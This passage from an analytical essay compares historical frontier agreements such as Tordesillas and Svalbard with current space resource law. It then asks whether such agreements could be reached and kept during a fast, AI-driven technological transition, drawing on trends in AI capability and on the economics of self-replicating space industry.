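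The cases are not independent either. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty, and Pardo used the Scramble for Africa to argue for a seabed regime. The sample also contains only one failure. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996), a review of research on the shared rules states set up for particular problems, warns that nobody can properly test an explanation of success on cases that nearly all succeeded. Two older agreements that were not used to draw up the list provide a partial check.

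### The Treaty of Tordesillas

In June 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal was to have the lands to the east and Spain those to the west. The abridged text in the University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* covers lands already discovered and any "to be found hereafter". Neither side could send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer. If either side's ships came upon land across the line by accident, that side had to surrender it immediately. In a longer translation from the Habele Institute, both crowns also promise to send ships to meet at Grand Canary within ten months and fix the line together.

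Several of the eight conditions were present when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. They were the only states then exploring on that scale, neither knew what lay on its side of the line, and there was still time to forestall a race. But other conditions were missing. Both states had ships at sea, expected riches and wanted to keep others out. Nobody could measure longitude at sea well enough to check compliance reliably. The treaty also did not spare all existing claims, since Portugal gave up its argument that an earlier papal grant covered the islands Columbus had found.

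Spain and Portugal agreed to divide territory that promised wealth and that both were ready to take, although the five cases suggest that such an agreement should have been impossible. They largely kept the bargain with each other, and when they quarrelled over the Moluccas, the spice islands in what is now Indonesia, they drew another line in 1529. An agreement therefore does not require low-value territory or the lack of a ready industry if the parties divide the territory instead of forbidding each other to take it.

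The Treaty of Tordesillas failed to restrain states that had not signed it. According to EHNE's *The Treaty of Tordesillas, June 7, 1494*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of European history, France, England and later the Dutch Republic held that the treaty bound only its signatories. Francis I of France is said to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. In 1494 the two states capable of claiming land overseas, Spain and Portugal, had both signed, but by the 1520s Francis was financing expeditions of his own.

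### The Svalbard Treaty

By the early twentieth century, companies from several countries had coal interests in Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago then called Spitsbergen. It had no indigenous population, and no state owned the land. Rossi (2016), in *A Unique International Problem*, describes three conferences, in 1910, 1912 and 1914, that tried to set up a joint administration. The 1912 draft would have kept the islands permanently terra nullius and closed to annexation, with Norway, Sweden and Russia running them together. Taxes on mining claims would have paid for an international police force.

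The governments broadly accepted joint rule but could not agree on who would exercise it. Germany wanted a seat on the commission, which Russia and Sweden opposed, and the United States wanted a veto to protect American economic claims. The delegates adjourned in 1914, days before the First World War began, after agreeing to meet again the following February.

After the First World War, the Allies recognised Norway's sovereignty over Svalbard in a treaty signed in February 1920. Norway had lost about half its merchant tonnage and some 2,000 sailors in the war, mostly while helping the Allies. Russia and Germany were not invited to the peace conference. The Soviet government accepted Norwegian sovereignty in 1924 in exchange for recognition of its own legitimacy, and Germany joined the treaty a year later.

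In return for sovereignty, Norway had to give citizens and companies of every party equal rights to fish, hunt and mine. It also accepted limits on taxation and military activity. Any state can join, and more than forty have, according to the Norwegian government's *Framework under international law*.

Svalbard lacked several of the conditions that help states forestall a race. The territory had some immediate value, and miners were already working it. Two capable states were outside the treaty at first. It was also fairly clear who would gain, and Rossi cites researchers who concluded from the draft treaties that the veil of uncertainty "was not thick". Agreement was easier because a company could mine without its own government owning the land, and because American owners had sold their coal tracts to Norwegian bankers in 1916, which removed one likely opponent.

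The Berlin Act had promised equal access in the Congo too. Norway kept its promise better, probably in part because it had its own treasury and did not need the islands to pay for themselves. Leopold's state, by contrast, ran short of money almost at once. Svalbard also had no population that a government could force to work.

Disputes returned when new resources became valuable. Churchill and Ulfstein explain in *The Disputed Maritime Zones Around Svalbard* that Norway has since declared a fishery protection zone reaching 200 nautical miles from the islands. Norway argues that the treaty's equal rights stop at the edge of the territorial sea, 12 miles out. Rossi writes in *Norway's Imperiled Sovereignty Claim over Svalbard's Adjacent Waters* that the European Union disagreed after the profitable snow crab spread into the area. Russia protested in 2015 when Norway invited bids for oil exploration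 nearby. It also calls Norway's control of the fishing illegal, but has mostly let Norway manage it, because unmanaged fishing would harm the fish stocks and therefore Russia.

The two checks leave only time as a condition that every agreement needed. This is consistent with Levy and colleagues, who expected a search for necessary conditions to be "frustrating and relatively fruitless" because states can reach agreement by several routes. Conditions do seem to affect which type of agreement states reach, though. In these cases, governments accepted bans on taking territory or resources only where they could earn little from them soon. Where there was more to gain, they agreed on a division or on equal access.

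### Signing an agreement and keeping it

Some conditions help governments sign an agreement but cannot hold it together for long. Uncertainty about who would win a race fades as explorers and companies learn what is there. Resources of little value can become worth extracting when prices rise or machines improve. In 1994, seabed minerals had little value and no industry was ready to mine them. The seabed regime came under serious strain when a company had the means to mine and the United States, which had never joined, offered it a route outside the regime.

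Including every capable party seems to matter more for keeping an agreement than for signing one. Spain and Portugal could sign a treaty without France, but they could not make France obey it. Being able to check compliance also matters more after signing. The Berlin powers could promise free trade without appointing inspectors, but the promise failed once Leopold had a reason to break it.

An agreement can still outlast the conditions that produced it. Levy and colleagues report that East–West rules on the Baltic environment and on Berlin kept working when relations deteriorated between 1979 and 1984, while cooperation suffered on subjects that had no such rules. One reason is that states can lose benefits while they negotiate a replacement. Suppose a state gets 4 units of benefit a year from an existing agreement and would get 5 from a better one, but only 3 a year during ten years of renegotiation.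 It would lose 10 units during the talks and need another ten years under the better agreement to make up the loss.

Agreements also help officials who want their government to comply. The same review cites a study that found the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences strengthened officials resisting violations in both Washington and Moscow. The United States nevertheless withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The difficulty of replacing an agreement discourages a state from leaving for slightly better terms, but it will not stop a state that expects to gain a great deal by acting alone.

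### The objection from worthless territory

A sceptic could argue that these agreements survived only because there was nothing worth taking:

1. Wherever an agreement has held, nobody stood to gain much by breaking it.
2. If obeying a rule costs a state nothing, its obedience is no evidence of what it would do when obeying was expensive.
3. On a rich frontier, some state would gain a lot by breaking the agreement.
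4. So the agreements that held are no evidence about rich frontiers.

The opening premise is largely true of the Moon, the Antarctic mainland and, until recently, the Area. Svalbard's earlier history also supports it. *The Svalbard Treaty*, published by Norway's parliament, says that territorial claims there tailed off for a long time after whaling moved from the coast to the open sea in the seventeenth century. *Cold War Treaties in a New World*, a comparison published in *Air and Space Law*, argues that commercial interest, rival claims and military conflict could destroy both the Antarctic and the outer space treaties.

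However, the premise is false in general. Coastal states mostly respect one another's rights to offshore oil within 200 nautical miles. Krill fleets stopped in August 2025 and again in August 2026, when they could have kept fishing for months. Svalbard's coal is a weaker counterexample, because the islands mattered to Norway and the mining companies but were a low priority for the great powers. It is still true, more narrowly, that no powerful state in these cases gave up a rich resource that it could have taken alone.

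Obeying a treaty early usually requires little sacrifice, but it can leave a state or company with more to lose by disobeying later. A company that signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority (ISA) while mining is unprofitable risks losing that contract if it breaks the rules once mining becomes profitable. This effect seems real but limited, because The Metals Company tried to keep its ISA contracts but still applied to the United States.

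A state's incentive to break an agreement about a frontier depends on what it would gain by doing so, not just on how much the frontier is worth. An Arctic state that broke the continental shelf rules could lose more than it gained, because the rules already give it most of what it wants. But a state would have reason to break even a generous agreement if it could take nearly everything without being stopped. A poor frontier can be harder to protect than a rich one if the rules give nothing to a state able to exploit it.

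Low value does not guarantee restraint either. Norway annexed part of Antarctica even though it probably had little to lose by leaving it alone. The objection therefore fails against agreements that give each capable state a good share, but it is much stronger against a ban that would make one state give up something valuable that nobody could stop it from taking.

### Other explanations of the same cases

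Moltz compared the Americas, Antarctica, the seabed and the Moon in 2009. He attributed peace in Antarctica to two superpowers that did not want a war there, doubts about the continent's value, and a climate that made settlement expensive. These factors overlap with two conditions, having few parties capable of taking territory and having territory that is worth little or expensive to hold. He expected less cooperation on the Moon than in Antarctica, but far more than in the Americas.

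His comparison also includes whether states accept territorial acquisition and whether a joint body governs the place. These factors can help explain why states keep an agreement, but not why they made it, because they are often part of the agreement itself. Moltz thought that relations between the leading states and their willingness to follow existing treaties might matter more than scarcity or technology. That may be right about keeping agreements, but it is less convincing about signing them, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on both Antarctica and the Moon while they were rivals.

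Young proposed causes that the eight conditions omit, including a simple solution that everyone can grasp, an outside shock and skilled leadership. The Antarctic negotiations arguably had all three, in Escudero's freeze, the arrival of the Soviet expedition and the work of Daniels. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, a project led by Young and Gail Osherenko tested his hypotheses on six Arctic cases and found contrary evidence for only two of the hypotheses, in one case each. But only one of the six cases had ended without an agreement. Leadership and shocks are also hard to score as absent, because historians looking back at a successful negotiation can nearly always find a capable diplomat and a recent crisis.

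Another line of research asks what kind of problem states face. Hasenclever and colleagues describe a ranking by the political scientist Michael Zürn, from the easiest problem to the hardest:

| Problem | What each side wants | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| **Assurance** | Restraint, if it can trust the others to hold back too | The Moon |
| **Coordination** | An agreement, though each prefers different terms | The Arctic shelf |
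| **Collaboration** | An agreement that it could profit by cheating on | Africa |
| **Suasion** | One state is content without an agreement, so the others must offer or threaten something | The Area and the United States |

The ranking fits these cases fairly well, although matching a case to a problem takes some judgement. It helps explain why the agreements need different rules. The Arctic states need little policing once they settle a boundary, but a free-trade promise like the one made at Berlin needs inspectors and penalties. The problem can also change after states sign, as it did for the Area once the United States had companies ready to mine under its own law.

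## What space law forbids and what it leaves open

Governments agree that no state may own the Moon, but they disagree about whether a company that mines ice there would own the ice it digs up and whether it could keep rivals away from the pit. A company could mine the ice without owning any lunar territory, but it would need answers to both questions.

Three documents address these questions. The Outer Space Treaty has 118 parties, according to *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026). The 1979 Moon Agreement has only 17. The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners launched in 2020. *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Vietnam became the 78th country to sign them in October 2026.

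| | Outer Space Treaty | Moon Agreement | Artemis Accords |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May a state own a celestial body?** | No | No | No |
| **May anyone own what they extract?** | Disputed | Not while it is in place; a future regime would govern mining | Yes, if they follow the Outer Space Treaty |
| **May anyone keep others away from a site in use?** | Disputed; states must consult about harmful interference | A station may use only the area it needs and may not block free access | States may set up temporary safety zones |

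Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans "national" appropriation, which in effect also rules out private ownership of land. A deed is worth little unless a state enforces it, and a state that enforced private ownership of lunar land would be acting as sovereign there. Article VI also makes states responsible for what their companies and citizens do in space. Some people have argued that the word "national" leaves individuals free to claim land, and Dennis Hope, an American, has sold deeds to lunar plots on that theory since 1980.

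### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement, as published by the United Nations (2002), makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It applies the same rules to the other celestial bodies in the solar system. Its parties promise to set up an international regime to govern mining when it "is about to become feasible". That regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped explore the Moon. Until then, parties may take samples and, during scientific work, use as much lunar material as their missions need.

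Article 11 of the Moon Agreement forbids anyone to own resources "in place". Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), which argues for private enterprise in space, points out that this ban does not cover ice that has already been removed. But the same article requires all resource activities to be compatible with the purposes of the future regime, including benefit sharing, so an early miner could own its ice without knowing how much of the income it would keep.

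*Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations from UN records. Argentina proposed the common heritage principle in 1970. The Soviet Union objected that its civil law had no concept of "heritage". It also wanted the agreement to cover only the Moon and opposed an American proposal that states announce missions sixty days ahead. The final text covers other celestial bodies, as the United States wanted, but requires states to provide information about their missions only after launch.

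The agreement passed partly because the UN space committee had grown from 24 members to about 50, many of them newly independent countries that feared a few rich states would monopolise the Moon. The committee worked by consensus, which pressed all its members to compromise. But a government that accepts a text to end a negotiation can still decline to ratify it.

The disputes of the 1970s explain the Soviet Union's absence better than that of the United States, which got its way on scope. Modern Diplomacy's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) gives a more likely reason for the American absence, which is that mining interests feared a tax on their profits for the benefit of poorer countries. The space lawyers Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) consider most of the criticism unjustified, and note that nearly all of it concerns common heritage and property rights. The agreement itself imposes no charge,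 but it asks governments to commit to a sharing system before they know its terms, and the countries closest to mining could tell that they were the most likely to pay. Industrial states had a similar objection to the seabed rules. Negotiators rewrote those terms in 1994, but nobody has done the same for the Moon.

Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal from the Moon Agreement in January 2023, about six months after it signed the Artemis Accords. Australia and Mexico belong to both, so at least some governments evidently consider them compatible.

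### National laws and the fishing analogy

In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own, use and sell the resources they obtain in space. Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková (2026), in *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*, note that the law also rules out any American claim to sovereignty over, or ownership of, a celestial body. Congress took the same approach in its 1980 seabed law, regulating people instead of territory.

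Other countries followed. Luxembourg's 2017 law provides that space resources can be owned and requires companies to get a ministerial authorisation for each mission. A 2019 law allows the United Arab Emirates to license resource activities. Japan's 2021 law gives a company ownership of what it extracts under an approved plan. Japan issued its first licence in 2022 to ispace, a Tokyo company that had agreed to sell NASA a little lunar soil for $5,000. The company's lander crashed in April 2023.

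Supporters of these laws compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though no state owns the water.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Fish stocks can recover, but a mined ice deposit would not on any useful timescale. A mine also has to occupy one spot for years, while a trawler passes through the water. International law expressly lists fishing among the freedoms of the high seas, whereas the Outer Space Treaty mentions only "use". And when states considered minerals under the high seas, most chose a common regime instead of leaving the minerals to whoever arrived first.

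The supporters can cite some past practice. American and Soviet missions brought back lunar rock and soil in the 1960s and 1970s, and no state seriously protested when the two governments treated it as their own. But the amounts were small and mostly for research, so other states had little reason to object.

Russia has criticised the national laws, and *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*, by the Russian scholars Pavlova and Klyuchnikova, examines how those laws conflict with established principles of space law. A draft preamble from the UN talks, dated May 2025 and published by the UN's office for space affairs (UNOOSA), includes a disputed line that would support the critics. It describes space resources as "an integral part of outer space". If ice remained part of outer space after extraction, the ban on appropriation might cover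 it too.

On balance, the fishing analogy shows that the national laws rest on a reasonable reading of the treaty, but not that it is the only one. A national law also cannot make other countries recognise a company's title. The company would have some protection in practice, because under Article VIII a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it has launched and registered. That would not cover the ice itself, which was never launched, but a rival could hardly take the ice without interfering with the launched tank that holds it.

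### Safety zones and two lunar programmes

NASA (2026) describes the Artemis Accords as practical principles for countries in its Artemis lunar programme. The Accords affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also introduce safety zones, areas where one operator's normal work or an accident could reasonably cause harmful interference. A state that sets up a zone is supposed to announce it, base its size on the operation, change it as conditions change and end it when the work ends. Other signatories promise to give notice and coordinate before operating inside a zone.

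The Accords derive safety zones from Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which does not mention such zones but requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before doing anything they expect to cause harmful interference. Aaron Boley and Michael Byers have criticised the zones as akin to national appropriation and as a way to keep countries that have not signed the Accords off parts of the Moon. *Safety Zones for Lunar Activities*, a paper for the Open Lunar Foundation, notes that others dispute this reading.

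Critics also object to how the United States wrote the Accords. According to The Strategist's *The Moon's Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* (2024), an American official told Reuters that a UN treaty would take too long and that negotiating with countries without space programmes would be unproductive. The Accords had 43 signatories in June 2024 and have grown quickly since. The number of signatories may influence how lawyers interpret the Outer Space Treaty, but most of them cannot reach the Moon by themselves and gave up little by signing.

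China and Russia have refused to join the Accords, which they consider centred on the United States. They are recruiting partners for their own International Lunar Research Station, planned for near the south pole. Some countries, such as Thailand, have joined both the Accords and the station project. But China has not promised to respect safety zones under the Accords. If Chinese and American crews wanted the same crater, the only rules binding both would be the general ones in the Outer Space Treaty.

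### A safety zone at a scarce ice deposit

Suppose a company finds a patch of ice 5 kilometres across in a dark crater near the lunar south pole, much richer than anything else nearby. Its government declares a safety zone with a radius of 3 kilometres because the machinery throws up dust. The zone covers the whole patch, about 20 square kilometres. The company mines 0.1 square kilometres a year, and the government keeps renewing the zone. After twenty years, the company has mined about 2 square kilometres, a tenth of the patch, and nobody else has been able to mine the rest.

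Whether this is appropriation "by means of use" depends on how those words are read. On a narrow reading, they only prevent a state from gaining title through use, so the government would comply with Article II as long as it claimed no right to the crater beyond the life of the mine. On a broader reading, they also forbid a state to use a place in a way that gives it the practical benefits of ownership. One of the main benefits is keeping everyone else out, which the government has done for twenty years.

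The narrow reading fits the history better, since the drafters were ruling out effective occupation as a route to sovereignty. But it would let a government keep others off the ice until none was left, then give up the zone without ever having owned the crater. The broad reading prevents this, but it could also prohibit an ordinary research base, which has to keep rovers from driving through its solar panels.

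A sensible test is whether the zone is larger or lasts longer than the danger requires. If the dust is harmful only within 500 metres, the zone should cover about 0.8 square kilometres, or 4 percent of the patch, and move with the machinery. A second company could then work the other side. A 3-kilometre zone would keep that company out unnecessarily, and could fairly be called appropriation. If the dust really is dangerous at 3 kilometres, the case is harder, because the zone is a genuine safety measure but still gives one company the whole deposit. The government could reduce the conflict by agreeing to share the site, for instance by having different companies mine in different years.

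Even if the zone does not breach Article II, it may breach other articles. Article I guarantees "free access to all areas of celestial bodies", and Article IX requires due regard for other states' interests. Schrogl (2026), a former chair of the UN space committee's legal subcommittee, argues that preventing others from peacefully using space cannot count as due regard. He was writing about interference with satellites, but the principle applies to the Moon too. However, due regard also protects the company already there. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first arrivals to take the best sites and later ones to work only where they do not interfere with the first.

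A government that objected to the zone could ask for consultations under Article IX, but no court would have automatic jurisdiction if the talks failed. The government would also struggle to check how far the dust travels. Article XII lets treaty parties visit one another's lunar stations "on a basis of reciprocity" and after reasonable notice, so a country without a station may have no right to visit. The stricter Moon Agreement omits the reciprocity condition, lets a party inspect with another's help, and obliges a state to enter consultations when asked, but the countries most likely to mine have not joined it.

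In GCSP's *“Due Regard” in Outer Space*, Schrogl also proposes asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the principle. The opinion would not be binding, but it could give governments a common definition of due regard before anyone has a mine to defend.

### The UN talks on resource principles

The UN space committee's legal subcommittee approved a working group on space resources in 2021. Riordan and colleagues report that some governments had opposed one because they thought existing law was sufficient and new rules might hinder innovation. UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* sets out a five-year plan for the group to finish a set of recommended principles in 2027. The UN also plans to hold its fourth major space conference, UNISPACE IV, that year.

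The group's leaders, Freeland and Ahmed (2025), in *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles*, used colours to separate the original text from changes made in meetings and from proposals that the group had not yet discussed in detail. Space Renaissance International's comments on a later version, from October 2025, show where the main disputes lay:

| Proposal without agreement | What it would change |
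|---|---|
| **Extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation** | Support the national laws and the Artemis Accords |
| **States should avoid depleting the resources of an area** | Restrict a miner that wanted a whole deposit |
| **States should announce their mining plans in advance** | Give rivals time to object |
| **States should consult those whose activities they may harm** | Make talks come before the mine |
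| **An international authority should approve or manage mining** | Create something closer to the ISA |

Governments already broadly agreed that miners should share relevant scientific data and, as far as practicable, restore a site afterwards. They had also set up a separate team to discuss consultation about lunar activities.

The subcommittee endorsed the working group's latest report in April 2026. According to the United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, the leaders were to circulate a consolidated draft by early September, and the group planned up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September. As of early December 2026, the principles remain unfinished.

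If the group succeeds, the General Assembly may adopt the principles as a resolution. The draft preamble describes them as not legally binding, which makes them easier to accept. A resolution can still lead to a treaty, as the 1963 resolution on space did within four years. But governments can already act on their preferred reading of the Outer Space Treaty, so those that want to mine have little reason to accept a restrictive compromise.

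### Leaving the Outer Space Treaty

Under Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty, any party can withdraw by giving written notice, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The party does not have to give a reason or wait for a review conference.

A state that left the treaty probably still could not lawfully acquire the Moon. The ban on national appropriation is widely regarded as customary law, and the General Assembly supported it unanimously before the treaty existed. A former party would find it hard to present itself as a persistent objector after decades of accepting the rule. The remaining parties could also refuse to recognise its claim. But none of this would physically stop the state, and a year is too short for most countries to build a lunar programme in response.

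A state that only wants to mine has little reason to leave the treaty, because it can argue that the treaty already permits mining. By leaving, it would lose rights that protect its satellites and equipment and gain a claim that few other states would accept. The treaty's vagueness about resources therefore makes it easier for states to stay, but also lets them take much of what they want. Withdrawal would become more attractive if a later agreement closed this loophole or if a state wanted permanent control of the ground.

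### How well the Antarctic and seabed precedents fit

The Moon has no inhabitants and, unlike Antarctica, no earlier territorial claims. The Strategist argues that the lack of claims makes resource rights simpler to negotiate there than in Antarctica. That is true of the land in general, but rights to the best sites may be harder to settle.

| | Antarctica | Deep seabed | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
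| **Good sites** | Ice-free ground is scarce, but research stations can share it | Nodule fields cover vast areas | Known prospects for ice are concentrated near the poles |
| **Who licenses mining?** | Nobody, because it is banned | The ISA, for UNCLOS members | Each state, for its own companies |
| **Who can inspect?** | Any party with a vote, at any time | The ISA, though its mining rules are unfinished | Other parties, after notice and on a reciprocal basis |
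| **How can a state leave?** | Only after an amendment stalls, then with two years' notice | With one year's notice | With one year's notice |

The seabed's cake-cutting rule would work poorly for the ice patch, because dust from one company's half might make the other half unusable. The ISA's alternative for sulphides, a share in a joint venture, would suit a single rich deposit better, but space has no equivalent of the ISA to hold that share on behalf of other countries.

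The closest precedent for current space law is the seabed in the 1980s, when several countries licensed their own companies and agreed not to license one another's sites. Signatories to the Artemis Accords are likewise expected to respect one another's safety zones, but the Accords include no register of mining sites or procedure for choosing between two applicants. Landing first is the surest way to get an exclusive site on the Moon, whereas a seabed company can get one by accepting the International Seabed Authority's terms.

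## Whether the conditions would hold during a fast AI transition

A fast AI transition is a period in which AI compresses decades of technological and industrial change into a few years or less. Space could then open faster than any of the earlier frontiers did, and mining and manufacturing there could become profitable before governments had agreed on who should take part in negotiations.

### The case for agreeing early

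The main argument for settling the rules in advance comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could bring about a century of technological progress within a decade.
2. The first country or company to build self-expanding industry off Earth could come to dominate the others without fighting them.
3. Star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first claims to them would last.
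4. Rivals have reason to share only while nobody knows who will win, because a guaranteed 20 percent is worth more to them than a 20 percent chance of everything.
5. Governments should therefore agree before the winner is clear.

The forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends on how quickly research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort would have to grow about 10,000-fold over ten years to produce that much progress. On their conservative projection, it would grow 10-billion-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

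Industry could then speed up too. In their example, a $100,000 robot does the job of a worker paid $50,000 a year, but for about five times as many hours. It earns about $225,000 a year after running costs, so it pays for itself in under six months. If its owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots could double about twice a year.

The claim about star systems is more speculative. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances, and a defender could surround its system with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. Whoever had industry in space would need few resources to send the first probes. By their calculation, accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute.

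One proposal is a temporary agreement that nobody send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval, which would leave time to decide how to divide what lies there. Within the Solar System, governments could ban large resource grabs or require UN approval for them. These limits could take effect only once they were needed, for instance when the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Forethought suggests that any new space law or treaty include a clause making travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement, and expects the clause to meet little resistance.

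*Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a reason for that optimism: governments care little about gains centuries away, so they can be generous with them. The guide acknowledges that experience may not bear this out. The Moon Agreement is some evidence against this reasoning, since the industrial states did not join even though mining was decades off.

### How fast technology could move

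The most common objection to the century-in-a-decade forecast is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a formula in which thinking accounts for 70 percent of research effort, and physical work and equipment for 30 percent. If research needed only thinking, thinking would have to increase about 22-fold for technology to advance ten times as fast. If it also needed physical work and equipment, and these stayed constant, thinking would have to increase about 80-fold, a small difference compared with a ten-billion-fold increase.

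But the formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. Suppose a mining robot takes five years to design and five years to test in space. An AI that designed it in an afternoon would only halve the total time, because the tests would still take five years. Simulation might shorten the tests, but a spacecraft still needs months or years to reach most asteroids. This is a fairly strong objection to the idea that industry in space could start very early. It is weaker once a factory there can build copies of itself, because most of the slow tests are over by then.

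The evidence from 2026 is mainly about software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. The Antarctic Treaty took about 18 months from the first talks to signing. At the reported rate, a 27-hour horizon would double five times in that period, to more than 860 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Ratification took nearly 19 months more, enough for another five doublings.

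The rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's rate, an error of that size would move a forecast by only about four months.

It is less clear how closely these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, counting tasks that the AI completed 80 percent of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If real work lagged behind the tests by a fixed time, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam also found that the gap was widening,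 which would mean a growing delay. Epoch AI similarly cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the speed-up it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, which it could not do for a new asteroid refinery.

Companies also differ on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in October, with people still involved even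 where AI had automated parts of the work. But in late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report is the better evidence because it was a formal assessment, but it was written before Google's latest models came out.

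Taken together, these findings suggest that AI research is moving about twice as fast as before at one leading company and perhaps at others. That is well short of a tenfold speed-up in technology generally. The difference matters a great deal for diplomacy:

| Negotiation | How long it took | Progress meanwhile, if technology moves twice as fast | If it moves ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
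| **Outer Space Treaty, from the two drafts to signing** | 7 months | 14 months' worth | 6 years' worth |
| **Antarctic Treaty, from first talks to signing** | 18 months | 3 years' worth | 15 years' worth |
| **UNCLOS conference** | 9 years | 18 years' worth | 90 years' worth |
| **Antarctic minerals, from first agenda to mining ban** | 19 years | 38 years' worth | 190 years' worth |

If events moved at twice their normal speed, governments could still conclude something like the Antarctic Treaty in time. At ten times normal speed, only the Outer Space Treaty's timetable looks at all likely to be short enough, and its negotiators could build on resolutions the UN General Assembly had passed years earlier.

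### Where the contest would be decided

One country or company could take control at any of three stages: on Earth, through the most powerful AI or the largest industry; in the Solar System, by capturing much of the Sun's energy; or among the stars, by settling them first. An agreement about space is useful only if no one has already taken control by the time it applies.

One power might become dominant before anyone expands into space. People use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so energy use could double about 13 times before it matched that sunlight. Even half that many doublings could let a leader pull far ahead. If growth also kept accelerating, an early lead would widen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which two economies follow the same accelerating path, but one is a step ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large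 as its rival at one point and about 150 times as large a step later. A power that far ahead could write the rules for space to suit itself.

The second stage depends on how many times the leader's machinery can double during its head start. Suppose a company puts 1,000 tonnes of machinery into space that can double itself every six months. A rival that starts two years later is four doublings behind, so it has to launch 16,000 tonnes to catch up. According to 80,000 Hours, launch to orbit on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy now costs less than $1,500 per kilogram. At that price, the first company would pay at most $1.5 billion for launch and the second at most $24 billion, which a large state could afford. But if the machinery doubles every month, the rival is 24 doublings behind and would need to launch about 17 billion tonnes, which it could not realistically do.

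Such growth also looks unimpressive in its early years. If the company starts with 1,000 tonnes and doubles that twice a year, it has about a million tonnes after five years and a billion after ten. At five years it has only 0.1 percent of its ten-year total, and other governments might reasonably take it for an ordinary mining business.

A ban on interstellar probes would come too late if the contest is decided in the Solar System. Whoever controlled much of the Sun's energy could probably stop or overtake other people's probes. Rules on asteroids and large solar collectors would then matter more, but they are harder to agree on because companies already want to mine asteroids.

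The first settlers might also be unable to keep their stars. A newly arrived probe has no dust cloud or industry to defend itself with and would need years to build them, so a rival that arrived soon after might have an even chance of winning. A temporary ban is still worth having, because nobody could recall or catch a probe travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light. Governments also give up almost nothing by accepting a ban while space industry remains small.

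### Whether the winner would keep its promise

An agreement to share benefits the eventual loser only if the winner honors it. Suppose a state with a 20 percent chance of winning is promised a 20 percent share if it stops racing. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, it should accept only if it thinks the promise is at least 45 percent likely to hold. If it expects a dominant winner to ignore treaties, it should race.

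The winner would gain relatively little by breaking the promise, however. On the same assumption, keeping 80 percent instead of everything means losing only about a tenth of the value, since the winner already has more than it can easily use. Forethought relies on a similar point when it argues that sharing would serve the leader's own national interest. But a tenth of the Solar System's value is still a lot to give up if nobody can enforce the promise. If value rose in proportion to the share held, the winner would give up a fifth.

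Treaties probably have most of their effect before anyone is dominant. While rivals can still interfere with a leader's launches or cut off its supplies, a clear rule helps them agree on when to do so. Forethought adds that China and the United States would each very likely find out if the other broke an agreement to slow down. They would then be in a repeated game, where cooperation is easier, unless a one-year lead could be decisive.

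### Rules written too early

Governments that agree on a treaty now would be writing rules for machines nobody has built. They have done this badly before, for instance in 1958, when they tied the limit of the continental shelf to drilling technology.

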